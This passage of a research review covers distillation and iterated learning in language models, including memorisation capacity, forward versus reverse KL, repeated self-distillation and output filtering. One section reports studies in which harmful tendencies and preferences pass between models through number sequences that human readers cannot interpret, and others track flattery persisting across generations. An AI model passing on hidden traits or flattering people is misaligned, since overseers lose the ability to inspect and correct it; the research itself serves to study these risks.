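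Which passages the students memorised depended heavily on the learner. The teacher and the baseline had both memorised 676 of the students' 706 passages. When Borkar and colleagues trained models from the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 families on the same data, the families had no memorised passages in common. Iterated learning theory would predict roughly this, since a learner's own biases influence what it retains.

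### How much can a student store?

However much information the teacher's outputs carry, the student can keep only as much as it has the capacity to store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training models on random tokens, which no rule can predict. They counted memorisation as the number of bits the trained model saves when it is used to encode its training data. As the training set grows, this total levels off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight) for GPT-style models.

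Estimates vary with the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained a family of small transformers on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train without changing the original model.

| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per trained parameter |
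|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented facts, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Invented facts, 100 exposures each | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8, depending on numerical precision |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, stored in LoRA adapters | 2.0 to 3.4 |

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such figures are too low because researchers train too briefly and tune too little. They showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times and found that the number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the length of its internal lists of numbers). However, this result concerns the weights outside the embedding table, which holds a list of adjustable numbers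 for every token. The table grew with the number of facts in their experiments, so it may have stored much of the information. The result so far doesn't refute a limit of a few bits per parameter for the model as a whole.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Borkar and colleagues' teacher could hold about 43 billion bits and their student about 5 billion. If a teacher uses most of its capacity, a much smaller student has to lose most of what the teacher stores, however wide the channel is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between size and knowledge to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they can recall.

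### Random tables and branching calculations

In Tang and Yang's artificial world, one can count exactly how many bits of fact a teacher has to pass on. Each "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of digits. A query applies a table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time, so it needs four lookups. The skill is combining several queries. In a chain, such as $((a\circ b)\circ c)\circ d$, each step uses the result of the one before. In a tree, such as $(a\circ b)\circ(c\circ d)$, the model has to work out separate branches, remember the results and then combine them.

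Tang and Yang took four base models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights and taught each one 20 tables and how to work through chains. They then trained one teacher on five more tables and another on trees that used only the original 20. Finally, they trained a copy of the starting model on each teacher by on-policy distillation.

The students learned the skill far better than the facts. They scored 79.10 percent on unseen trees, compared with 0.72 percent when the starting model served as its own teacher, but 13.12 percent on single queries about the five new tables. On seven-step chains that used only those tables, they scored 0.54 percent.

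These scores understate how much the students learned about the tables, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. In one error that Tang and Yang print, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135. If the students' knowledge was spread evenly over the tables, getting 13 percent of queries right would mean knowing about 60 percent of the entries, since $0.6^4$ is about 0.13. A seven-step chain needs 28 lookups, so at that level of knowledge nearly every chain would fail. But the tree problems used only tables that the students already knew well.

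On real questions, even the skill transferred only partly. The student's mathematics score rose by six points, which closed a quarter of the gap to its teacher's score of 43.78 percent.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual target in on-policy distillation, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ with $p$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, is called reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two, so that the teacher's probabilities supply the weights:

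$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

The effect on training is clearest in the gradient, which shows how each version changes as the student's raw score $z_v$ for a token rises:

$$\text{forward: }\;p_v-q_v\qquad\qquad\text{reverse: }\;p_v\left(\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

*D^2-OPD* (2026) points out that as the student's probability for a token approaches zero, the gradient of forward KL with respect to the token's score approaches $-q_v$, where $q_v$ is the teacher's probability for the token, while the gradient of reverse KL vanishes. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99 percent while the student gives it 0.1 percent. The gradients for the right answer are then about −0.99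 for forward KL and −0.011 for reverse KL, so forward KL pushes the student towards the right answer about 86 times as strongly.

Tang and Yang's main experiments used reverse KL. When they switched to forward KL and kept everything else the same, accuracy on the new tables rose from 10.95 to 54.10 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95 to 94.10 percent for Gemma-2-2B. Training on the teacher's text instead of the student's barely changed these forward-KL scores. The direction of the KL had little effect on skill: Qwen3-4B solved 76.8 percent of unseen trees with reverse KL and 76.4 percent with forward KL. Qwen3-4B did better on both tests with ToDi, which mixes the two directions token by token, scoring 64.3 percent on tables and 86.4 percent on trees.

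Tang and Yang attribute the difference to the vanishing gradient, but that is probably only part of the explanation. There are only ten digits, and Tang and Yang observe that their students spread probability over several digits they failed to distinguish. If a student gives every digit 10 percent and the teacher gives the right one 99 percent, the gradient of reverse KL is still about two-thirds as large as that of forward KL. The gap may also be larger because they distilled at about a thirtieth of the learning rate used to train the teachers, and because they used a single random seed.

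In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check. Their teacher is the same model as the student, except that its prompt includes the correct answer. They trained students on news more recent than the models' original training data. With forward KL and the text of the correct answers, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions about this news rose from 1.5 to 38 percent. Switching to reverse KL lowered its accuracy.

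But forward KL wasn't enough when the student wrote the training text itself. One such method reached only 10 percent with the same model. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the student's wrong answers, because the teacher then has to predict what comes next in text that is already wrong. This problem hardly arises with Tang and Yang's tables, where the right digit at each position doesn't depend on the other digits of the answer, whereas one wrong name in a sentence about the news can change everything that should follow.

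### Is the bottleneck too narrow for facts?

It is tempting to explain Tang and Yang's result with the bottleneck, since a learner can rebuild a rule from a few examples but can't rebuild an arbitrary fact. That argument applies when facts are missing from the training data, and here they were not. All five new tables together contain only

$$5\times100\times\log_2 10\approx1{,}661\text{ bits}$$

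Each distillation prompt contained an average of 2.8 queries about the new tables, or about 11 lookups. With 20,000 prompts, each of the 500 entries came up about 450 times per pass through the data, and the students made three passes. Even one sampled digit per lookup would have conveyed every entry hundreds of times.

Storage wasn't the limit either. Tang and Yang trained LoRA adapters of rank 16, and a higher rank gives an adapter more weights for a given model. Tan and colleagues stored about 1.2 million bits, roughly 700 times what the tables required, in a rank-1 adapter for a model with half a billion weights. The forward-KL students also recalled far more than the reverse-KL students, although both used the same prompts and the same kind of adapter. The training objective therefore explains the failure much better than the prompts or the adapter's capacity does.

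Reinforcement learning has a related limit. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers to some training problems. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the secrets. A model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model's own successful attempts, stored none, because it rarely produced the secrets by chance. As with reverse KL, what the model already tended to produce limited what it could learn. In iterated learning terms, such methods increase the influence of the student's prior without reducing the amount of data.

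### Do stronger teachers make better students?

Some researchers have found that small students learn poorly from much more capable teachers, a problem they call the capacity gap. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) examined this gap in students trained on chains of thought, the reasoning a teacher writes out before it answers. They repeated an earlier experiment on mathematics and added the students' scores before distillation. Distillation had made the students worse in most cases, so the earlier comparison between teachers had mostly shown which teacher harmed its students less.

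The next experiment used 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher contributed every problem it had solved correctly, whereas the earlier study had kept only problems that both teachers solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks. Eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap, in which the weaker teacher produced better students when the students were very small. When the comparison was between teachers that wrote short and long reasoning, only two of ten tasks showed signs of a gap.

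Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap doesn't consistently dominate, and that the stronger teacher is preferable when two teachers differ greatly. This seems reasonable, although the capacity gap effect was common, appearing in eight of 11 tasks. Most of the results come from single runs with small test sets. The stronger teachers' advantage came mainly from solving more problems, which gave the students more examples, and their reasoning on any given problem seems to have mattered less.

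### Correct answers with harmful reasoning

When developers train a model on chains of thought, they often keep only those that reach the correct answer. If a model can't solve a problem, some developers show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning is safe to train on. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems, once with the answers shown and once without. They kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the two sets.

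On a test of 500 problems, the copy trained on solutions written without seeing the answer scored 95.1 percent, almost the same as the original model, while the copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9 percent. On olympiad problems, they scored 71.7 and 44.4 percent respectively. Length doesn't explain the difference, because cutting the solutions written without the answer to the length of the others hardly changed the result. Seeing the answer lowered the score by only about one point when the instructions were neutral, but by 16 points when the model was asked to reason towards the answer.

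The student learned to state an answer early, even though it no longer had access to the right one. It also failed to finish 7.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student. Lee and colleagues found no such penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where a model can choose an answer without deriving it.

When a student model trains on solutions whose author already had the answer, it learns from them as if the author had been searching for it. This clearly breaks the Bayesian theory's assumption that learners know how their data came about. A filter that checks only final answers can't detect the problem, because every solution passes.

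### What a single score leaves out

Wang argues that developers should report what a student loses as well as what it retains. The losses he lists include well-calibrated confidence, resistance to adversarial inputs, accurate citations and the ability to decline only the right requests. He proposes that each distillation paper include a short statement of which abilities matter for the intended use, how the researchers tested them, and why any losses are acceptable.

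Zhu and colleagues' news experiment shows why this would help. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the news with forward KL, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.5 to 65.2 percent. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 36.5 percent. A developer who checked only the news questions and MMLU would have concluded that the model had learned new facts and had lost almost nothing.

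Wang accepts that measuring every ability would be expensive and that some differences between teacher and student are improvements. Borkar and colleagues' student lost nearly all the passages that only its teacher had memorised word for word. If those passages contained private information, losing them would be a good reason to use the student instead.

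## What happens when distillation is repeated?

A student that is much smaller than its teacher may have to lose something. Self-distillation avoids this complication because the student and the teacher have the same architecture. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, tried it with image classifiers and found that students can beat their teachers. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Each new network started from different random weights and learned the previous network's soft labels for the training photographs, without seeing the correct answers. These are the error rates on other photographs, in percent:

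| Weights in the network | Original | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | – |

Every first student improved on its teacher, but later generations did so less consistently. Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Furlanello and colleagues trained the smallest network's first student twice, from different random weights, and got error rates of 17.61 and 16.95 percent. That gap is larger than most of the changes between later generations.

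Surprisingly, the students improved without any information that their teachers lacked. One possible reason is that soft labels show which categories resemble each other. To test this, Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities for every answer except the most probable one. These students still beat their teachers, but by less than students with intact soft labels, so the resemblances explain only part of the gain.

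The method also lowered the perplexity of two small language models, from 80 to 77 and from 72 to 69, but only when the students trained on the real text as well as the teacher's probabilities.

### Shrinking the noise, then the signal

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain why self-distillation can help at first and then hurt. They analyse learners that fit a curve to data while paying a penalty for complicated curves. Such a curve is a sum of components, such as a broad trend and finer wiggles. Each round of training multiplies component $k$ by

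$$\frac{d_k}{c+d_k}$$

where $d_k$ measures how easily the learner represents that component and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. Components with a small $d_k$ shrink fastest.

Suppose the labels contain a real trend of size 1, which keeps 95 percent of its size in each round of training, and random noise of size 0.5, which keeps 50 percent. With a constant penalty, the results are:

| Rounds of self-distillation | Trend | Noise | Squared error |
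|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.161 |

The first round of distillation halves the noise and removes only a twentieth of the trend. By the fifth round, little noise remains and the student is worse than the original model. Real fine detail would shrink as fast as noise of the same kind, because the learner has no way to distinguish them.

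In Mobahi and colleagues' analysis, the penalty also grows. Each round stops at the same error tolerance, which becomes easier to reach as the labels shrink, so the shrinkage speeds up until the curve collapses to zero. When they put image classifiers through more than ten rounds, accuracy on new photographs showed the same rise and fall.

This is close to what iterated learning theory predicts for learners that choose the most probable hypothesis. Fitting a curve with such a penalty gives the most probable curve under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and repeated self-distillation moves the curve to that centre. Finite sampling does not cause this loss, because every student sees the teacher's exact predictions for the same inputs.

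### Mixing in the original labels

The chain doesn't have to get worse if each student also sees the original labels. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, study linear regression in which each student's training target is

$$\xi\times\text{teacher's prediction}+(1-\xi)\times\text{original label}$$

Pareek and colleagues show that more rounds never increase the expected error if one chooses the best $\xi$ for every round. This is because mixing predictions and labels makes it possible to shrink each component by a different amount. In the example above, two rounds could remove the error completely, but the second student's target would have to be about 5.4 times its teacher's prediction minus 4.4 times the original label. Finding these weights would require knowing which component was noise. They choose their weights using separate validation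 data, and on real datasets the error fell by up to 47 percent.

The theoretical gains from repeated self-distillation can be much larger. If the true signal lies entirely along the strongest direction in the data, the advantage over a single round can grow in proportion to the number of directions, $r$. However, the proven advantage is only about $r/517$, so it doesn't guarantee any gain with fewer than about 500 directions.

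*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) shows how many rounds are worthwhile. If the data have $s$ directions that are stronger than the rest, all by different amounts, $s$ rounds give the lowest error that any method in a broad class can reach, and fewer rounds do worse. If all directions are equally strong, self-distillation has no advantage over ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty.

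These results fit the earlier findings on fresh data, because the original labels play the same role as fresh data. In Mobahi and colleagues' chains, only the first model is trained on those labels.

### How numbers can carry a preference for owls

Soft labels contain information about the task, but in subliminal learning, traits pass between models through unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) found that models could pass on harmful tendencies, as well as a liking for particular animals, such as owls, through number sequences.

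This can happen because the same weights affect what a model writes about owls and what it writes about numbers. Training a teacher to like owls slightly changes its number sequences, and a student that imitates these sequences tends to change the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for students that start from the same weights as the teacher. Let the teacher take one small training step $\Delta=-\eta\nabla L$ from those weights, where $L$ is low for a model that likes owls. Let $J$ be the table of how much each weight affects the model's output on numbers. Imitating the teacher's numbers then moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the resulting change in $L$ is proportional to

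$$\nabla L\cdot J^{\top}J\Delta=-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\le 0$$

A small step of imitation therefore can't weaken the student's preference for owls, and it strengthens that preference unless the teacher's numbers haven't changed at all. The proof assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, because $J$ may be completely different in another model.

In practice, shared starting weights are not strictly required. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect can also occur between models that behave alike, and that another team found ordinary text can transmit traits between different architectures. The training method also matters. According to the same review, the effect disappeared in the experiments of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* when researchers trained all of the student's weights.

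### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether the preference survives repeated distillation. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 90 answers that all mentioned owls. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the continuations made up of digits, spaces and simple punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those and wrote the next set of numbers, and so on for ten generations. In these restart lineages, only the first teachers trained on any text about owls.

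The researchers then used 20 prompts, three times each, to ask each model to choose an animal. The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Owls appeared in 55.6 percent of answers in the first generation and still appeared in 21.1 percent in the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

Vo and colleagues also compared the teachers' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, with those of the original model. They used the average difference as a direction and measured how far each student had moved along it. To keep the test independent, they calculated the direction for each lineage from the other two lineages' teachers. The students kept 71 to 80 percent of their teachers' movement after one step and 56 to 58 percent after ten.

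The internal measure also detected the preference when the students' answers didn't show it. Training and testing had both used Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their activations still pointed in the owl direction for every question. When the researchers added these students' average shift in activations to the original model as it wrote, the model mentioned owls in 19 percent of answers, even without the system prompt.

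Two control lineages help rule out other explanations. One started from a model with no owl training, and its students showed almost no movement in the owl direction. In the other, the teacher liked owls but mostly wrote words when it should have written numbers. Only 444 of its 30,000 continuations passed the filter, and its students did not pick up the preference. But under the default system prompt, their activations still moved 15 to 18 percent as far in the owl direction as their teacher's, so some movement in that direction isn't enough to show that a model likes owls. Adding either control lineage's shift to the original model produced no owls at the strengths Vo and colleagues used for their main comparison.

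The number of examples also mattered. When Vo and colleagues trained students on just 444 examples from a successful lineage, owl mentions on an earlier set of questions fell from 37 to 4 percent, close to the original model's 2.5 percent. A narrow enough bottleneck can therefore prevent the preference from being passed on at the first step.

The exact percentages are weak evidence about lineages in general. Vo and colleagues ran only three successful lineages and chose two of them because an unusually large share of their teachers' output passed the filter. They used one model, one strong preference and small LoRA adapters. A preference for owls is much simpler than a capability such as long division, so the experiment doesn't show that capabilities would last as long.

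### Why the loss slows down

The first step caused the largest loss, but it was also the only one in which the teacher had trained on owl text and the student on numbers. The later steps are easier to compare. At each step from generation 1 to 5, the models kept an average of 86 percent of their owl mentions and 95.5 percent of the internal measure. From generation 5 to 10, they kept an average of 93 percent of the mentions and 98.5 percent of the internal measure per step.

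The chain with two languages fades at a constant rate because only one eigenvalue affects its speed, but a chain with more possible states can have several. If a trait is a mixture of parts that fade at different speeds, the fast parts disappear first and the average loss slows down. For example, the formula

$$0.63\times0.99^{k}+0.20\times0.60^{k}$$

gives 0.74 in generation 1 and 0.57 in generation 10. Its average retention per step rises from 95 to 98.5 percent, almost exactly as in the internal measure. Mobahi and colleagues' components behave like this too, since each has its own rate of shrinkage. I chose the numbers in the formula to fit the data, so the match isn't evidence for it, but it shows that a slowing loss does not refute a Markov chain.

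Vo and colleagues describe the same slowdown with a power law, in which each doubling of the number of generations reduces the internal measure by about 7 percent. The two formulas give nearly identical values over ten generations but diverge later. At generation 100, 45 percent of the teacher's movement would remain under the power law, compared with 23 percent under the formula above.

If the decline in owl mentions stopped completely, it would be harder to reconcile with the theory. Every generation restarts from a model that almost never mentions owls, so a chain that converges to its prior should eventually stop mentioning them too. A curve that levels off at 23 percent fits the rate of owl mentions slightly better than one that falls to zero. But the rate had already fallen to 21 percent in the last generation, and Vo and colleagues consider ten generations too few to tell whether the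 decline has stopped permanently or is continuing slowly.

### What a reader of the data can't find

Human iterated learning has no counterpart to this kind of transmission. People pass on more than they intend, such as an accent or a favourite word, but another listener could notice these too. A child can't pick up a parent's liking for owls by hearing the parent recite numbers, because parents and children have nothing like shared starting weights.

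The Bayesian theory can still describe what happens. A teacher that likes owls produces slightly different numbers from one that doesn't, so $P(d\mid h)$ differs slightly between them. A student with the same starting weights can respond to this difference even though a reader can't interpret it, so the apparent content of a training set is a poor guide to how much passes through the bottleneck. The theorem assumes that learners know how their teachers produce data, and restart lineages may fit this assumption better than people do.

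### Traits in ordinary text

Traits can also last when the training text openly expresses them. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". In restart lineages, the traits usually faded or stayed about the same. With enough examples, bliss lasted at least 20 generations.

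Traits occasionally grew stronger, but small changes in the amount of data could reverse this. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and almost disappeared when it trained on 26. This looks more like chance than the steady amplification that Ren and colleagues predict. When the models wrote free-form documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

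Inherit lineages behaved differently under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Traits often grew from generation to generation, sometimes to an extreme, but this mostly stopped when every generation restarted from the original weights. The result shows that inherited weights can let a trait build up, but this DPO setup, unlike ordinary imitation, also rewards models for moving away from the original.

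### When each student is smaller than its teacher

Developers often distill a large model into a smaller one, which could then teach an even smaller one. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, offer a theory of such lineages. They reduce each model to two probabilities: that it answers a harmless request and that it refuses a harmful one. Before distillation, each student has lost a share $\alpha$ of its teacher's tendencies. Distillation then pulls its responses towards the teacher's with strength $\gamma$. The lineage can pass on its behaviour indefinitely only if $\alpha$ is below

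$$\alpha_c=\frac{\tanh\gamma}{1+\tanh\gamma}$$

Above this threshold, both probabilities drift to 50 percent. The threshold is below one half however large $\gamma$ is, and is about 0.42 when $\gamma=0.9$.

The decline can be slow. Once a lineage is close to tossing a coin, each generation multiplies what remains of its tendencies by

$$\tanh\gamma+(1-\alpha)(1-\tanh^2\gamma)$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the remainder shrinks by a factor of 0.96 each generation, so it halves about every 17 generations. Such a lineage could easily look stable in an experiment with five generations.

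Yi and colleagues also consider students that all start with the same tendencies. These lineages end in the same state regardless of the first teacher, as expected from the convergence theorem, but that state can exaggerate the starting tendencies. If the students initially handle 80 percent of each kind of request correctly, the lineage ends up handling between 80 and 94 percent correctly, depending on $\gamma$.

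Some of the theory's other predictions are hard to believe. For example, if students lose nothing before distillation, a lineage that begins with 60 percent correct responses to both kinds of request eventually reaches 100 percent without any outside information. This happens because the teacher's tendencies affect each student twice, as its starting point and as evidence. Yi and colleagues compare their formulas for single models with published data, but they haven't tested the threshold on an actual lineage. It's also unclear how $\alpha$ relates to the number of weights a student has.

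### Capabilities over many steps

Very few experiments follow a capability through many rounds of distillation. Mobahi and colleagues distilled image classifiers for more than ten rounds, but comparable work on language models uses fewer rounds and usually aims to improve the model rather than measure what it loses.

*LoOPSD* (2026) reports six rounds of self-distillation with Qwen3-4B, tested on school mathematics problems with only 128 tokens for reasoning. Accuracy reached 51 percent when the researchers built a stronger teacher from the current model in every round, compared with 26 percent for ordinary self-distillation. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) examines how often to update the teacher when a model learns spatial reasoning from itself. Training became unstable and collapsed when the teacher changed after every training update, and progress stalled when the teacher never changed. The model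 kept improving only when the teacher was updated between rounds.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), three rounds of training raised the share of a model's programs that launched cleanly from 9 to 42 percent, but the model trained only on programs that passed a strict automatic check. None of these three experiments shows what would happen to an existing skill if ten fresh students learned it in turn, with no stronger teacher and no filter. Tang and Yang's artificial world would be a good place to test this.

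## Can choosing which outputs to train on preserve or add capabilities?

In the theory of iterated learning, everything a learner produces goes on to the next one. Developers rarely train on model-written text this way, because they usually discard some of it first. Let $w(x)$ be the chance that an output $x$ passes the filter. If the next model learns the remaining text exactly, its probabilities are

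$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,w(y)}$$

Choosing which outputs to train on is what biologists call selection. Unlike neutral drift, it favours some variants over others. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are correct, and a filter passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. The odds of a correct answer then double in each generation, so the share of correct answers rises to 33 percent, then 50, 67 and 80. But an output with zero probability stays at zero, because a filter can only choose from what the model writes.

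### Filters that reward typical text

One common approach is to keep the text to which a model assigns the highest probability, since improbable text is often garbled. Le compares this to conformist copying, in which the chance of someone copying a common behaviour is higher than the share of people who already do it. Rare behaviour then disappears faster than it would by chance alone.

Le tested several filters on the trigram lineages. Each model wrote twice as much text as the next one needed, and the filter kept half of it. These are the results for Darwin after 12 generations:

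| Sentences kept | Rare words kept | Rise in perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 0.20 | 7.7-fold |
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7-fold |
| Those the model itself found most likely | 0.24 | 7.9-fold |
| Those a reference model found most likely | 0.02 | 11.2-fold |
| Those that best matched word sequences in human text | 0.03 | 107.5-fold |
| Those with more rare words | 0.56 | 12.3-fold |

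Filtering by the trigram model's own ranking made little difference, but the same filter had a large effect on OPT-125m. After ten generations, lineages that kept the most likely half of passages retained 5% of their rare words, compared with 57% for lineages that kept a random half. Their output also became much more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. Le attributes this to neural networks differentiating more sharply between likely and unlikely passages.

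The reference model had learned from sentences the lineage never trained on, taken from the same book, so it brought in outside information. The lineage still lost nearly all its rare words. This suggests that the quality filter of Guo, Wu and Yiu preserved variety partly because of what its judge checked, and not only because the judge had trained on a lot of human text.

A filter that favoured rare words preserved more than half of them, but perplexity rose faster than with no filter. The filter also kept mistakes, because they often occur in the same sentences as rare words in a model's output. Le also cites an experiment in which a detector of machine-written text prevented collapse. Such a detector penalises whatever models overuse, so it too works against conformity.

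### Choosing whom to learn from

People can also choose their teachers based on how well they performed. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested this with 3,450 participants. Each saw six images with a hidden order and had to sort them by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the two images swapped places. Participants earned more for using fewer comparisons, and afterwards they described and demonstrated their strategy for the next generation of participants.

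Participants formed 20 populations of 12 generations each. In ten populations, they could see the previous generation's scores before choosing up to three of its members to learn from. In the other ten, they chose without seeing the scores. The populations came in pairs that shared a first generation, whose members worked alone.

The two most common strategies were selection sort and gnome sort, both known to computer scientists. Selection sort makes a fixed series of 15 comparisons, so it is easy to describe and always works. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images, and each result determines the next step. It sometimes needs only five comparisons but is harder to learn. In the first generation, 16 percent of participants used selection sort and 13 percent used gnome sort.

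In the last four generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations where people couldn't see scores, and gnome sort dominated eight of the ten where they could. Average scores in those generations were 0.43 without visible scores and 0.51 with them, compared with 0.33 for people working alone.

As iterated learning theory would predict, the populations without visible scores moved towards the strategy that people found easiest to learn. Visible scores counteracted this. Only 35 percent of those who learned from a high scorer became high scorers themselves, so, ignoring rediscovery, each high scorer had to attract about three learners just to be replaced, which was possible because learners could see the scores.

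Participants in the first generation had already discovered gnome sort, so selection preserved a rare discovery rather than producing a new one. By contrast, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes chains in which an algorithm contributed solutions that people tended to miss. Performance improved for a while, but later generations didn't sustain the gain, partly because people copied the algorithm less often than they copied equally good human solutions.

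### How reliable does a checker have to be?

Thompson and colleagues' participants saw accurate scores, but a developer's checker may make mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many it can make. They consider a model that labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share $p$ wrong. A checker passes correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a new model trained on what passes becomes perfectly accurate if

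$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and otherwise gets everything wrong. The condition amounts to saying that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Without a checker, the limit is 50 percent wrong labels. If the checker passes every correct label and a quarter of the wrong ones, it is 80 percent. A mediocre checker can therefore rescue very poor data.

The researchers tested this on a small transformer trained to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answers were within 1 percent of the right values 20.2 percent of the time. When it listed 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one was right 60.4 percent of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2 percent of the time, so the model's own probabilities were a poor way to pick out the right answers it produced.

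New models trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, which had trained on only 200,000 correct ones. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models overtook the original at a $p_*$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker passing 54 percent of wrong answers. About two-thirds of the training answers were still wrong at that point, so the formula was too pessimistic here. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas with two classes all wrong labels agree. Outperforming the original model is also easier than being perfect.

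A model that writes better outputs isn't necessarily better at choosing which outputs to train on. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles and compared ways to choose summaries for training. Keeping the summaries to which a fine-tuned Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Keeping those to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a model better than the original.

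Feng and colleagues filtered once and measured average quality, while Le filtered ten times and counted rare words, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Llama-2 also summarised many articles it hadn't trained on, and Feng and colleagues point out that these articles were new information. They also point out that the filter could favour easy articles.

### Where repeated filtering leads

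Over many generations, a checker's consistent errors matter more than its random ones. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse linear regression with a checker that accepts only data within a range around its own predictions. They prove that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the lineage converges to the centre of that range. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the lineage ends up.

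This is the convergence theorem with the checker in the role of the prior. If the checker is slightly wrong, the lineage can improve at first and then get worse. Suppose the true value is 0, the first model's estimate is −1, and the checker's influence moves the estimate halfway to 0.3 in each generation. The next three estimates are −0.35, −0.03 and 0.14. The second of these is very close to the true value, but later estimates move away from it, towards 0.3.

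Yi, Liu and colleagues also trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a checker kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for each digit. The best resulting model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the checker had trained on those same 60,000 images, so the models it filtered for had indirect access to them. With checkers trained on fewer images, the models stopped improving early or got worse.

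The amount of data also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell when developers filtered by reward but kept the amount of data constant. Performance usually kept improving in lineages where the amount of data grew.

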